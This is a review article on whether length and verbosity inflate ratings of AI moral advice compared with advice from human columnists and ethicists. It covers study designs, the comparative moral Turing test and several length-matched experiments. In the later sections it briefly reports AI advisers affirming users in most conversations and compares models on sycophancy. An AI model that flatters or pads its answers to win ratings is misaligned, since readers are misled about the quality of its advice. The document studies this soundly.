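# Length and Verbosity Effects on Ratings of AI Moral Advice

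## What is rated, who rates it, and where length comes in

Moral advice is an answer to a question about what someone ought to do, or about whether an act is wrong. Many people now put such questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since 2023, several research groups have compared the models' advice with advice written by humans, usually by asking readers to rate both. The AI answers have tended to be rated as highly as the human ones or higher. They also tend to be longer. In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT's answers were twice as long as the columnists'. A high rating might therefore reflect the reasoning or the amount of text. Researchers have only partly answered how much length alone raises ratings, whatever the quality of the reasoning, and mostly for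 GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which newer systems have since overtaken.

### How a rating study works

The pilot study in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) has a typical design. The study, run in the autumn of 2023, used twenty dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' letters. In one letter, a man who has hidden a trust fund from his spouse throughout their marriage asks whether to confess. Each letter had two answers, one by GPT-4 and the one Appiah had published. The researchers did not tell raters who wrote each answer. Some raters saw a single answer and scored its usefulness from 1 to 7 (an absolute rating), while others saw both and picked the more useful one (a pairwise comparison).

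The two formats can give different results for the same texts. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023), an earlier account of that pilot, reports that lay raters from the survey platform Prolific gave Appiah's advice an average of 5.05 on a seven-point scale and GPT-4's an average of 5.06. Yet the lay raters who had to choose between the two picked GPT-4's in 311 of 517 cases, about 60%. Apparently, a difference too small to change the ratings can still affect a choice. Length probably didn't cause this particular gap, because the researchers had prompted GPT-4 to write about as much as Appiah does. But the format probably also affects how raters judge length. Raters who see two answers side by side can compare their lengths directly, whereas raters who see one answer at a time can only compare it with the length they are used to. Some researchers combine the formats.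 For *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters scored four answers to a Reddit-style post one by one and then ranked them. Two of the answers came from Reddit users and the others from GPT-4o and GPT-5.

Raters also vary. Terwiesch and Meincke recruited laypeople, MBA students and a panel of eighteen experts (four pastors, a rabbi and thirteen academics). A rater can also be a model judge, a language model that scores answers or chooses between them. Humans and model judges do not always agree. *The human-authorship halo* (2025), which studies literary style rather than ethics, reports that humans who did not know the authorship chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time, while thirteen AI models doing the same task chose it 49.4% of the time, close to an even split.

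The effect of length also depends on what raters are asked. Terwiesch and Meincke asked about usefulness, and concede that the word may have confused people, since one reader might take it to mean "actionable" and another "compassionate". Howe and colleagues asked which of two answers was more balanced, more complete, more empathetic, more helpful and simply better. An answer that covers more ground nearly always takes more words, so asking which answer is more complete comes close to asking which is longer, much more so than asking which is more balanced.

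Researchers hide authorship because readers react to the label as well as to the text. In *The Moral Turing Test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024) had 230 people evaluate yes-or-no moral verdicts, each with a short justification, from humans and two GPT-3.5 models. In the moral scenarios, raters preferred the models' answers but were less likely to agree with answers they believed a machine had written. Meincke and colleagues saw a similar but smaller effect in their main experiment with GPT-4's advice, where 53.2% preferred the human expert when labels named the sources and 46.3% did without labels.

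### The comparative moral Turing test

These studies build on a thought experiment. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if a human questioner cannot tell its replies from a person's. In *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000), Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed a version that limits the conversation to morality. They also sketched a variant in which the judge reads paired descriptions of what a human and a machine did and tries to pick out the machine, as Thomas and Hussain summarise in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test* (2023).

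Allen and colleagues saw a flaw in both. A machine could fail by being too good, because a judge would soon learn to spot the party that always behaved better. They proposed the comparative moral Turing test, in which the judge compares the moral quality of the two parties instead of guessing which one is the machine. The machine passes if its answers or actions are judged at least as good as the person's.

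Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, turned this into an experiment with written answers. They showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages on why some act, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, is or is not wrong. Philosophy undergraduates had written one passage in each pair, and the researchers had picked the best of what 68 students submitted. The other passage was GPT-4's first reply. For each of ten qualities, the raters chose "Response A", "Response B" or "no preference". GPT-4 came out ahead on seven, including intelligence, fairness and trustworthiness, and behind on none, so it passed the comparative test. The researchers then told participants that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked them to identify it. Four in five participants were right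 on more than half of the pairs. GPT-4 therefore failed the ordinary test despite passing the comparative one, which is the case Allen and colleagues had worried about.

A pass shows that judges thought the machine's answers were at least as good as the person's, but not why. A machine could pass by reasoning better or, if judges are easily impressed, by writing more. GPT-4's first attempts were much longer than the students' passages, so Aharoni and colleagues capped its answers at 600 characters to avoid biasing the ratings. Even so, when participants were later asked how the human and computer passages had differed, 70% selected response length. These were explanations after the fact, and only seven people had suspected a machine before being told. Still, they suggest that length could help reveal authorship. A rater who has learned that chatbots write at length may recognise one without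 a label, and may then rate it lower.

Some philosophers reject the test altogether. Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, call it insufficient for judging an autonomous system. They would rather verify a design that represents its norms explicitly and allows its decisions to be inspected. Thomas and Hussain object that someone can talk well about morality and act badly. Their objection applies less to studies of advice, because the system only gives the advice and the person who asked for it does the acting. Arnold and Scheutz's objection still applies, because a reader's opinion of a paragraph reveals little about how the system produced it.

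### One question, three answers

Suppose a reader writes that their father is ill and has asked them to keep it secret, and wants to know whether to tell their sister. A short answer might run:

> I would not tell your sister yet. It's your father's illness, so he should decide who hears about it and when.

That is 25 words, with a verdict and one good reason. The same advice can fill 100 words:

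> This is a truly difficult situation, and it is clear how much you care about your whole family. Questions like this one are never easy, and there are strong feelings on every side. That said, I would not tell your sister yet. The illness is your father's, and it is for him to decide who hears about it and when. In other words, this is his news, and the choice to share it belongs to him. At the end of the day, what happens to private information about a person's own health should really be up to that person alone.

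Here is a different answer, also of 100 words:

> I would not tell your sister yet. Your father is the one who is ill, and he should decide who hears about it and when. But I would go back to him this week and ask him to tell her, or to let you. You could tell him that she may want time with him while he is still strong, and that she can't get that time back if she learns too late. I would also find out whether the illness runs in families. If it does, your sister may need to be tested, and his wish for secrecy would matter much less.

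Length is the number of words, characters or tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in an answer. Padding is added text that repeats or decorates an answer without adding a reason, a fact or an option, like the extra 75 words in the padded answer. Elaboration is added text that contributes something new. The elaborated answer offers a way out that the short one lacks, gives weight to what the sister stands to lose, and raises a possibility that could reverse the verdict. Verbosity is more length than the content needs, so the padded answer is verbose and the elaborated answer, which is exactly as long, is not.

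Both answers are 100 words long, so a researcher who records only length will treat them as the same. Counting characters or tokens instead would not help, because the answers differ in what their added words contribute, and someone has to read them to judge that.

Reading the answers does not always settle whether added text is padding or elaboration, either. The last sentence of the padded answer states a general principle where the short answer only applied one, and a strict reader could count that as a kind of reason. The sympathetic opening is even harder to classify. It counts as padding because it gives the reader nothing to act on, but a rater in Howe and colleagues' survey who had to say which answer was more empathetic would have been right to consider it. Elaboration is also not always good, since an answer can add three new considerations that are all foolish.

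### Ratings without an answer key

Length bias is a rater's tendency to score a longer answer higher when its quality is no better. To detect it, a researcher needs a way to judge quality independently of the rating. This is easy in arithmetic. If a rater prefers the longer of two solutions that reach the same wrong total, length has clearly affected the rating. Moral questions seldom allow such a check. Terwiesch and Meincke say that most ethical dilemmas have no unique "optimal" solution, which is why they used perceived usefulness instead.

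Asking experts does not supply the missing answer key. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned to give advice in medical ethics from the verdicts of a professional ethicist. It needed one definite verdict for each training case, so it could not learn from ethicists who disagreed, and ethicists disagree about cases, principles and whole frameworks. People would disagree in much the same way about the father's secret, even if they read the elaborated answer correctly. Someone who thinks that a promise to a sick parent settles the matter may find it worse than the short answer, because it ends by looking for grounds to break the promise, while someone who puts the sister's health first will find it far better.

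So a rating of moral advice mixes the rater's view of the verdict with their view of the reasoning. Garcia and colleagues helpfully asked about the two separately, but then averaged the replies into one agreement score. Terwiesch and Meincke point out that averaging across raters adds another distortion, because it penalises controversial advice. An answer that half the raters score 7 and the other half score 1 ends up below an answer that everybody scores 5, even if the person with the dilemma needed the first one. A paragraph of inoffensive padding is unlikely to divide raters in this way.

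### Confound or mediator

Whether a researcher should correct for length depends on why the answers differ in length. A confound is a difference between two answers, other than the one under study, that could explain the ratings. Suppose the study is about quality of reasoning, and the human adviser wrote the short answer about the father's secret while the AI wrote the padded one. If raters prefer the AI's answer, length is a confound, because the reasoning is the same in both and only the 75 extra words (or the warmth in some of them) could explain the preference.

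Suppose instead that the AI writes the elaborated answer, and that its reasoning is better and takes more words to set out. If the fuller text is what raises the rating, length is a mediator, a step through which a cause (here, better reasoning) produces its effect (a higher rating).

A 25-word limit leaves the padded answer with only its one reason, which makes the comparison fair. But the same limit cuts the talk with the father, the sister's lost time and the inherited illness from the elaborated answer, so raters would not see the advantage of an adviser who had thought of all three. A statistical adjustment for word count has the same problem, because it treats both cases as 100 words against 25.

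Style, like length, may confound the ratings. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the high ratings to style. Researchers already try to keep style similar. Aharoni and colleagues corrected the grammar of both sets of passages and cut phrases such as "In my opinion", and Terwiesch and Meincke gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's columns to imitate. Aharoni and colleagues acknowledge that style and content may be hard to separate even in principle, since readers use word choice to interpret a passage.

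There are three possible explanations for the ratings. Length itself may raise them, in which case raters would score an answer higher even if the added words were padding. Raters may instead prefer AI advice for another quality, such as its tone or balance. Or longer moral answers may often be better, because they have room to discuss people and consequences that short answers leave out.

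## The view that length itself raises ratings

The simplest explanation for the high ratings of AI moral advice is that raters reward length. The case for it combines findings from several fields:

1. Readers can seldom check whether moral advice is right.
2. People who cannot or will not check an argument take its length, or the number of points it makes, as a sign of strength.
3. AI answers tend to be longer than the human answers beside them.
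4. So readers rate AI advice above its merit.

There is good evidence that AI answers tend to be longer and that, in other fields, extra length can improve people's opinion of a text. Proponents of this view infer that readers of moral advice respond the same way, and further infer that the ratings exceed what the advice deserves.

### Can readers check moral advice?

Someone whose father is ill cannot look up whether to tell their sister, and neither can a person rating the advice. Even when a question has a right answer, people have trouble judging from an AI's explanation whether its answer is correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed American adults exam-style and trivia questions, each with an answer and explanation by GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked them to estimate how likely the answer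 was to be correct.

The researchers then measured how often a participant was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. The rate was about 59% to 60% for participants and 75% to 78% for the models' internal probabilities, compared with 50% for guessing. When participants overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Participants who thought they knew a subject well were not measurably better at judging the model's answers.

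These people lacked facts, for instance about physics. Someone reading about a husband's hidden trust fund may not be missing any facts, and probably has opinions about honesty in marriage. They can notice if the advice leaves out the spouse. So the premise holds better for the verdict, which nobody can look up, than for the reasoning, which readers can at least compare with their own experience.

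### Length as a sign of strength

The psychology behind the argument dates from around 1980, when Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, distinguished two ways of responding to a persuasive text. A systematic reader works through the arguments, while a heuristic reader saves effort by relying on a simple rule, such as "experts are usually right". Chaiken expected people to read systematically when something important depended on their opinion. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, explain how people could learn the rule that longer arguments are stronger, if the strong arguments they meet tend to be longer and more detailed.

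Richard Petty and John Cacioppo ran the best-known test of this view in 1984. According to the Japanese-language article *petty cacioppo 特集論拠の質と数は区別しよう* (2016), 168 students read a proposal to introduce a graduation exam, either the next year or in ten years. The text gave three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak. Students who would not have to sit the exam found nine arguments more persuasive than three, and the quality of the arguments made little difference to them. For students who might have to sit it, additional arguments made the proposal more persuasive if they were strong and less persuasive if they were weak.

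Chaiken's results four years earlier were different. In her first experiment, students read an interview in which a university administrator gave two or six arguments, either for sleeping less or for a three-term academic year. Some students expected to discuss that topic at a later session, and others expected to discuss a different one. Six arguments moved the first group about 1.7 points further than two did on a 15-point scale, but moved the second group only about 0.8 points further, which was not statistically significant. The second group's opinions depended more on whether the administrator had praised or insulted students.

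Chaiken had predicted this pattern, because she regarded extra arguments as content and likeability as the shortcut. But the difference between the two groups could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.24), so her experiment is weak evidence about which readers respond to the number of arguments.

*Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* describes a failed attempt to reproduce the 1984 pattern. The researchers again used three or nine arguments, and made some students feel involved by letting them vote on questions for their final exam. The number of arguments had no significant effect on either group. The researchers suspect that mentioning the exam made everyone read carefully.

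Adding an argument is elaboration, though, so it doesn't test whether padding raises ratings. Wood and colleagues came closer to testing this by varying the number of words used to make the same arguments. They gave 120 students an interview with a speaker who opposed environmental preservation. The long arguments averaged about 160 words and the short ones 71 to 83. The long versions had a little more detail, but test readers had rated the two versions as similar in strength. Beforehand, each student had listed relevant beliefs and past actions, to measure how much they could draw on when judging the arguments.

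Among the students who had listed least, the long version shifted opinion about 1.5 points further than the short one on a 15-point scale. Length had no detectable effect on the other students' opinions. This fits the idea that people who can't check an argument judge it by its length, but the overall test for a difference between the groups was not significant.

The students also rated how strong, convincing, carefully thought out and fair the message was, and length had no significant effect on those ratings. This fits poorly with the view that length itself raises ratings, because raters of moral advice also score a text, and nobody measures whether it has changed their minds. The long version did make the speaker seem somewhat more expert, mainly to the students who had listed most.

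Psychologists also disagree about why shortcuts work. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) challenge the division of persuasion into two modes and propose a single process. Pierro, Mannetti and colleagues (2005), in *Informational length and order of presentation as determinants of persuasion*, argue that earlier experiments compared shortcuts and arguments unfairly, because the two differed in how hard they were to process and where they appeared in the text. Length could still be an influential cue on these accounts, since readers can see it before they start reading.

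### Experiments that lengthen the text

The best evidence that padding raises ratings comes from academic peer review. For *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues took ten reviews from NeurIPS 2022, a machine learning conference, and padded them from an average of 268 words to 755. They repeated headings and summaries, wrote out multiple-choice answers as sentences and copied in the reviewed paper's abstract. They then randomly assigned 458 people who had reviewed for the conference or overseen its reviewers to evaluate either an original or a padded version.

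The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. Each evaluator saw only one version, so length can affect ratings even when readers have no shorter text for comparison. On a separate five-point scale, the gain was largest for coverage (0.83) and smallest for understanding of the paper (0.25). The padding covered nothing new, so ratings of completeness may be especially vulnerable to length bias.

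This conflicts with Wood and colleagues' 1985 finding that length did not change students' ratings of the message. The newer trial deserves more weight because it had almost four times as many participants and nearly tripled the length of the text, while the 1985 study roughly doubled it.

Repetition may be part of the reason. People judge repeated statements to be more valid than new ones, presumably because they seem familiar. *The Impact of Repetition-Induced Familiarity on Agreement With Weak and Strong Arguments*, by Moons, Mackie and Garcia-Marques, builds on this finding with experiments in which seeing an argument twice could make it more persuasive. The padded answer about the father's secret gives its one reason several times in different words, so it might be more persuasive even to a reader who doesn't notice its length.

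In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues tested length by having 179 people judge answers with AI-written explanations of three lengths. The researchers set no limit for the long version and told the model to use as few words as possible for the short one. The third version gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [B]".

Long explanations made people more confident than short ones, and short ones made them more confident than none. The Bayes factor for long against short was 25, meaning the data were 25 times as likely if length mattered as if it did not. But the long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants were more confident in the right one 54% of the time with long explanations, compared with 57% with no explanation.

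Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people processed the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue. The long explanations did contain more reasoning, but the extra reasoning didn't help these readers spot errors.

This may not apply to moral advice. Steyvers and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to longer, open-ended questions, which requests for moral advice usually are. They also measured confidence that an answer was correct, whereas participants in advice studies usually judge whether an answer is useful or better than another. Someone could find an answer helpful without being confident that it is right.

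The more recent *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) gives limited help because its findings are correlations and do not isolate length. It measures how much users' confidence grows after conversations with a language model, and links that growth to the wording and explanatory features of the model's replies. The link also depended on the user. Expressing confusion or asking for help went with larger gains in confidence among users who showed a lot of insight in the conversation, but with smaller gains among those who showed little.

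### Are AI answers longer?

ChatGPT wrote more than the columnists in Howe and colleagues' study, and GPT-4 wrote more than the students in Aharoni and colleagues' study until the researchers capped its answers. In the explanations that Steyvers and colleagues collected with no length limit, the median was 115 words for GPT-3.5, 95 for GPT-4o and 64 for PaLM 2. When the prompt asked for as few words as possible, the medians fell to between 24 and 34.

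Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may encourage long explanations, because developers tune models on people's choices between answers and people tend to prefer the more detailed ones.

The premise that AI advice is longer is true of models' default output, but models can write less when told to. It is not true of studies that matched the lengths, such as Terwiesch and Meincke's.

### From longer answers to inflated ratings

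If readers use length as a cue and AI answers are longer, the effect on ratings could be large enough to matter. Goldberg and colleagues' result suggests that, if moral advice works like peer review, nearly tripling an answer's length with padding would add roughly half a point on a seven-point scale. GPT-4's and Appiah's average ratings were almost identical, so half a point would put either of them clearly ahead.

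That calculation probably overstates the effect in a typical advice study. In Howe and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's answers were twice as long as the columnists', rather than three times. At least some of the extra text presumably made new points, which may deserve a higher rating. To show that AI advice is rated above its merit, a researcher would need to know how much of the extra text was padding and how much credit raters gave for the padding alone. None of the experiments on length described so far used moral advice.

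### Other people's dilemmas

The main objection to this view is that someone with a real dilemma has good reason to read closely. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) found that students with a stake in an issue responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while students without one responded mainly to the expertise of the source. The 1984 experiment supports the objection more strongly, because adding weak arguments made the text less persuasive to involved readers. Someone who has to decide this week what to tell their sister might find 75 words of padding irritating and think less of the advice.

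This objection is persuasive about people who ask for advice, but the ratings come from other people. Terwiesch and Meincke's lay raters, for example, were judging letters from strangers. Nothing happens to a rater if the man with the trust fund takes bad advice, so raters resemble the students who thought the exam was ten years away. Length bias could therefore inflate the published ratings but have little effect on people with a dilemma of their own. This makes the view more convincing as a criticism of the studies than as an account of how users respond.

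However, raters without a stake are not necessarily swayed by length. In Wood and colleagues' experiment, length changed the opinions only of students who knew little about the subject, and most adults know something about family secrets. They may know much less about how a will works or when an illness is hereditary, so the effect of length could vary between dilemmas. Knowledge does not reliably prevent the effect either, since Goldberg and colleagues' evaluators were specialists and still gave padded reviews higher scores.

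Having a stake doesn't guarantee a fair reading either. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a dissertation, describes earlier findings on this as "somewhat unstable". Its own two experiments gave some support to the idea that a personal stake produces unbiased reading only when people have few existing thoughts about the topic. Someone who has worried about a decision for weeks has many such thoughts, and may read every word and still prefer the answer they had hoped to hear, whatever its length.

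"Quality" also has a limited meaning in this research. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) explains that Petty and Cacioppo called an argument strong if it produced mostly favourable thoughts in readers, whether or not it was sound. Their involved students paid attention to how convincing the arguments were. Someone who reads moral advice just as closely may notice padding and still accept a bad argument that most people find convincing.

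## The view that AI moral advice is preferred for something other than length

Length cannot explain why raters prefer an AI's advice to human advice of the same length. Two groups of researchers compared GPT-4 with professional advice columnists after bringing its answers to about the columnists' length. In both studies, raters who had to choose picked GPT-4 more often. People who take this view conclude that raters like something else about the advice, but it is harder to establish what that is and whether it makes the advice better.

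### GPT-4 at the columnists' length

Howe and colleagues chose advice columnists because they usually try to respond to the letter writer's feelings, while earlier studies had compared chatbots with people who were not trying to be kind. In one of those studies, physicians on a Reddit forum answered medical questions in 52 words on average. Howe and colleagues randomly chose five letters from each of ten columns, including Miss Manners, Dear Prudence, Ask a Manager and The Ethicist. The fifty letters therefore cover office life and everyday awkwardness as well as ethics, and only five come from a column specifically about ethics.

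In June 2023 the researchers gave each letter to GPT-4, asked only for a response, kept the first answer, and removed phrases such as "I am a chatbot". They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant read one letter with both answers and had to choose between the answers on each of the five questions.

In the first survey, which had 404 participants, GPT-4 had no length limit and averaged 280.9 words, compared with 142.2 for the columnists. For a second survey, with 401 participants, the researchers told GPT-4 to use fewer words than the columnist had used on the same letter, and its average fell to 143.2. Participants still preferred GPT-4's answers on all five questions.

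The paper shows the size of these preferences only in a bar chart. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gives better advice*, a news report on the study, puts the share choosing GPT-4 at about 70% to 85% in the first survey and slightly lower in the second. The test statistics Howe and colleagues published for the length-matched survey imply that about 77% of participants found GPT-4's answer more complete, 75% more balanced, 74% more helpful, 73% better and 69% more empathetic.

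Participants were probably not reacting to who wrote the answers. When asked which answer a computer had written, 54% were right in the first survey and 49% in the second, no better than guessing. In Aharoni and colleagues' study, by contrast, most people could tell. The preference in the length-matched survey therefore probably came from something in the text other than its length.

### What equal length rules out

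The length-matched survey shows that GPT-4 did not need longer answers to win, but length could still have helped when its answers were longer. For example, GPT-4 could win 73% of choices at equal length because of its tone, and win several per cent more when it writes twice as much.

Measuring how much length added would require comparing the two surveys, which Howe and colleagues did not do formally. Their notes to the results explain that each test compares a share with 50%. The test statistics are larger in the first survey (15.5 against 12.8 for completeness), but this does not by itself show an effect of length, because the researchers calculated them differently. Their model for the first survey allowed for some letters favouring one side more than others, and they dropped that allowance in the second survey after their software warned of a problem with the fit.

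Completeness had the largest test statistic in both surveys, so the 85% that The Decoder read off the chart is probably the share favoring GPT-4 on completeness. If so, that share fell by about eight points when the lengths were matched. The lowest share, probably for empathy, went from about 70% to 69%. With some 400 people in each survey, chance could easily produce a gap of five or six points. A modest effect of length on completeness is therefore plausible, but it would account for only about 8 of the 35 points by which GPT-4 beat an even split, and less on the other questions.

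A formal comparison would not isolate length either, because GPT-4 wrote new answers for the second survey. A model that has to halve its answer may drop the padding and keep the reasons, or it may drop a useful suggestion, and either choice changes the quality as well as the length. Goldberg and colleagues avoided this problem in their peer review trial by padding existing texts.

Matching the average lengths also leaves differences within individual pairs of answers. GPT-4 was told to stay under the columnist's word count, but its answers averaged one word more, so some must have been longer than the columnist's. If raters favoured GPT-4 more on those letters, length was still helping it in the second survey. Howe and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could check this.

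Finally, answers of equal length can still differ in padding, as the two 100-word answers about the father's secret do, so raters who prefer GPT-4's answers may prefer them for their elaboration. A length-matched comparison can therefore show that raters prefer one text for some reason other than its word count, but it can't identify the reason.

### GPT-4 in Appiah's style

Meincke and colleagues matched style as well as length. Their prompt gave GPT-4 an Appiah column to imitate and asked for first-person narration and three or four long paragraphs. Language models are bad at counting words, so Terwiesch and Meincke revised the instructions about paragraphs and sentences until the answers were the right length. GPT-4's answers averaged 323 words and Appiah's 343. Appiah's varied about twice as much in length, so the two answers in a pair could still differ greatly in length.

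The results for the three groups of raters were as follows.

| Raters | Appiah's average rating (1–7) | GPT-4's average rating (1–7) | Choices for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 5.05 | 5.06 | 311 of 517 (60%) |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 135 of 263 (51%) |
| Experts | 4.94 | 4.92 | 61 of 110 (55%) |

Across all ratings, Meincke and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 points lower to 0.48 points higher. This range includes anything from a small disadvantage to a moderate advantage. When raters had to choose, they picked GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. Of the three groups, only laypeople had a statistically significant preference. Experts also chose GPT-4 more often than not, but 110 choices are too few to detect a preference of that size.

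Even the laypeople's preference may be smaller than it looks. In the main experiment, the 212 laypeople who saw no labels chose GPT-4 only 53.7% of the time. This figure is based on about twice as many choices as the pilot's. It may be slightly too low, because a programming error removed the planned attention checks and careless answers move the result towards 50%.

These results support the view less than Howe and colleagues' results do. With length held about equal, GPT-4 had no clear advantage in ratings and a small one in choices, which is roughly what we would expect if length drives the ratings. But Meincke and colleagues never tested a longer GPT-4 answer, so they cannot show that extra length would have put it ahead. They also removed GPT-4's usual style when they controlled for length.

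### GPT-4o against the same columnist

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) also used The Ethicist, and its results favour the AI more clearly. In the first of two studies described in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 American adults rated moral explanations written by GPT-3.5-turbo and by other people. They judged the model's explanations slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful.

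In the second study, 900 people rated advice from GPT-4o and from Appiah on fifty dilemmas. GPT-4o's advice scored higher on moral correctness, trustworthiness, thoughtfulness and accuracy. The nuance ratings did not differ significantly.

Dillion and colleagues also found that GPT-4o used more moral language and more positive language than Appiah, which could explain part of its advantage but not all. This finding would support the view that raters respond to something other than length if the answers were about equally long. The Decoder does not give their lengths or mention any adjustment for length, so the result cannot be treated as length-matched.

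There are two other reasons for caution. Participants often recognised the AI's text, unlike those in Howe and colleagues' surveys. Meincke and colleagues also point out that some of the columns may predate GPT-4o's training cutoff, in which case the model could have learned from Appiah's own answers to the letters it was given.

### Why GPT-4 did less well against Appiah

At equal length, GPT-4 won about 73% of choices against Howe and colleagues' columnists but only 57% against Appiah. One possible reason is that GPT-4 was told to write like Appiah, which would remove its advantage if raters like the way ChatGPT normally writes. Dillion and colleagues' result fits this explanation, because GPT-4o outscored Appiah with answers whose wording differed measurably from his.

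Another possibility is that Appiah gives better advice than most columnists, or at least advice that suits this kind of test. His answers were more than twice as long as the average column in Howe and colleagues' sample, so he had more room to explain himself. Some of the other columnists write partly to entertain. The five letters from The Ethicist in that sample can't settle the question, because only about forty participants per survey judged them. With forty choices, a true share of 60% could easily appear as anything from 45% to 75%.

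The two studies also used different raters, but this explains less of the difference between their results. MBA students lowered the average in Meincke and colleagues' pilot, but the laypeople alone still chose GPT-4 only 60% of the time in the pilot and 54% in the main experiment. Both studies recruited their laypeople online, though from different platforms.

Imitation seems the most likely of the three explanations, because GPT-4o's success against Appiah is hard to explain if he was too strong an opponent. But GPT-4o is a different model, and its answers may have been longer. A better test would give raters an Appiah column, a GPT-4 answer in his style and a GPT-4 answer in its own style, all the same length.

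### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies test newer models and other kinds of advice, but they mostly don't separate length from other features of the advice. In Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with GPT-5.5, and others with another participant. The researchers told them truthfully which kind of adviser they had.

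Participants rated GPT-5.5 as more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, and its advice as more convincing and of higher quality. The differences were large, at around 0.9 standard deviations. But GPT-5.5 wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 64.5 for the human advisers, a far bigger gap than in Howe and colleagues' first survey.

GPT-5.5 was also more likely than the human advisers to explain its recommendation and to share facts about the charity. It affirmed what the participant was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. The advice itself was much the same. When advisers suggested an amount to donate, GPT-5.5 suggested about £37 and the humans about £36, so participants probably didn't prefer GPT-5.5 because it recommended something different. They may have preferred it for its reasons, its affirmation or the amount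 of text, but the study can't distinguish between these.

The higher-rated advice had no detectable effect on behaviour. Participants donated an average of £25.80 after talking to GPT-5.5, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

A newer model does not necessarily earn higher ratings either. In *When AI Gives Advice*, raters experienced in giving advice ranked both GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular Reddit replies to posts about self-discipline. GPT-4o did better than GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, the tendency to please the reader instead of being objective. The posts were about well-being, not morality, but the result is a reason not to assume that the findings for GPT-4 would grow stronger with each new model.

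Among the recent studies, the one with the closest match in length between AI and human text is about persuasion. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that AI-written donation appeals outperformed human ones, although they were harder to read. The AI's appeals averaged about 36 words, slightly fewer than those by academically trained writers (38.7) but more than those by paid lay writers (30.0). An appeal this short has little room for padding or reasoning, so it is unclear how far the result applies to advice that runs to several paragraphs.

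### What raters may like instead

Tone is an obvious alternative explanation. Howe (2023), in *Move over, agony aunt*, describes a marine biologist in California who had fallen in love with a man who was moving to the Rocky Mountains. She did not want a long-distance relationship. GPT-4 sympathised, suggested finding somewhere to live that suited both careers, and said that whatever they chose should feel right to both of them. The columnist told her to pull herself together and try it for six months.

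A reader could prefer GPT-4's answer because it is gentler or because it offers a compromise. Some readers would surely prefer the columnist's answer, which is funnier and commits to a recommendation. Howe thinks tone matters a great deal. In earlier research, users rated GPT-3.5's social advice poorly even though it often understood the situation well, and Howe thinks this was because the model neglected their feelings.

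Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, looked more closely at tone. They used short pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up, fifty by people and fifty by GPT-4, chosen because earlier readers thought they sounded human. In the first experiment, 641 participants rated GPT-4's advice higher for overall quality, by 4.02 to 3.58 on a five-point scale. It also scored higher for recognising the friend's feelings and for wanting to help, but not for seeming to share those feelings. Telling participants that a human or an AI had written the advice made no significant difference to any of these ratings.

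This pattern suggests that raters were responding to particular qualities. If GPT-4's advice had made a better general impression, because of its length or for any other reason, it should have scored higher on shared feeling too. However, Festor and colleagues selected the texts for sounding human, not for length. A longer message might show that the writer understands the problem and wants to help without suggesting that they have been through it.

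AI advice also tends to reassure people where human advice tells them what to do. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) counted words and phrases in thousands of online replies and found that language supporting action outnumbered language validating feelings by about five to one in human advice, while validation outnumbered action by about four to one in AI advice. Validation may help explain why raters find AI answers more empathetic, but it isn't always what they want. For four letters in Meincke and colleagues' main experiment, people who had read both answers, with labels, were less likely to choose the AI than people who had read only the letter. These letters were less emotional than the rest (one was about unattended belongings on a beach), and Appiah had given clear instructions on them while GPT-4 had been more abstract. The researchers noticed this only afterwards, and in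 only four letters, but it suggests that the appeal of GPT-4's advice depends on the problem.

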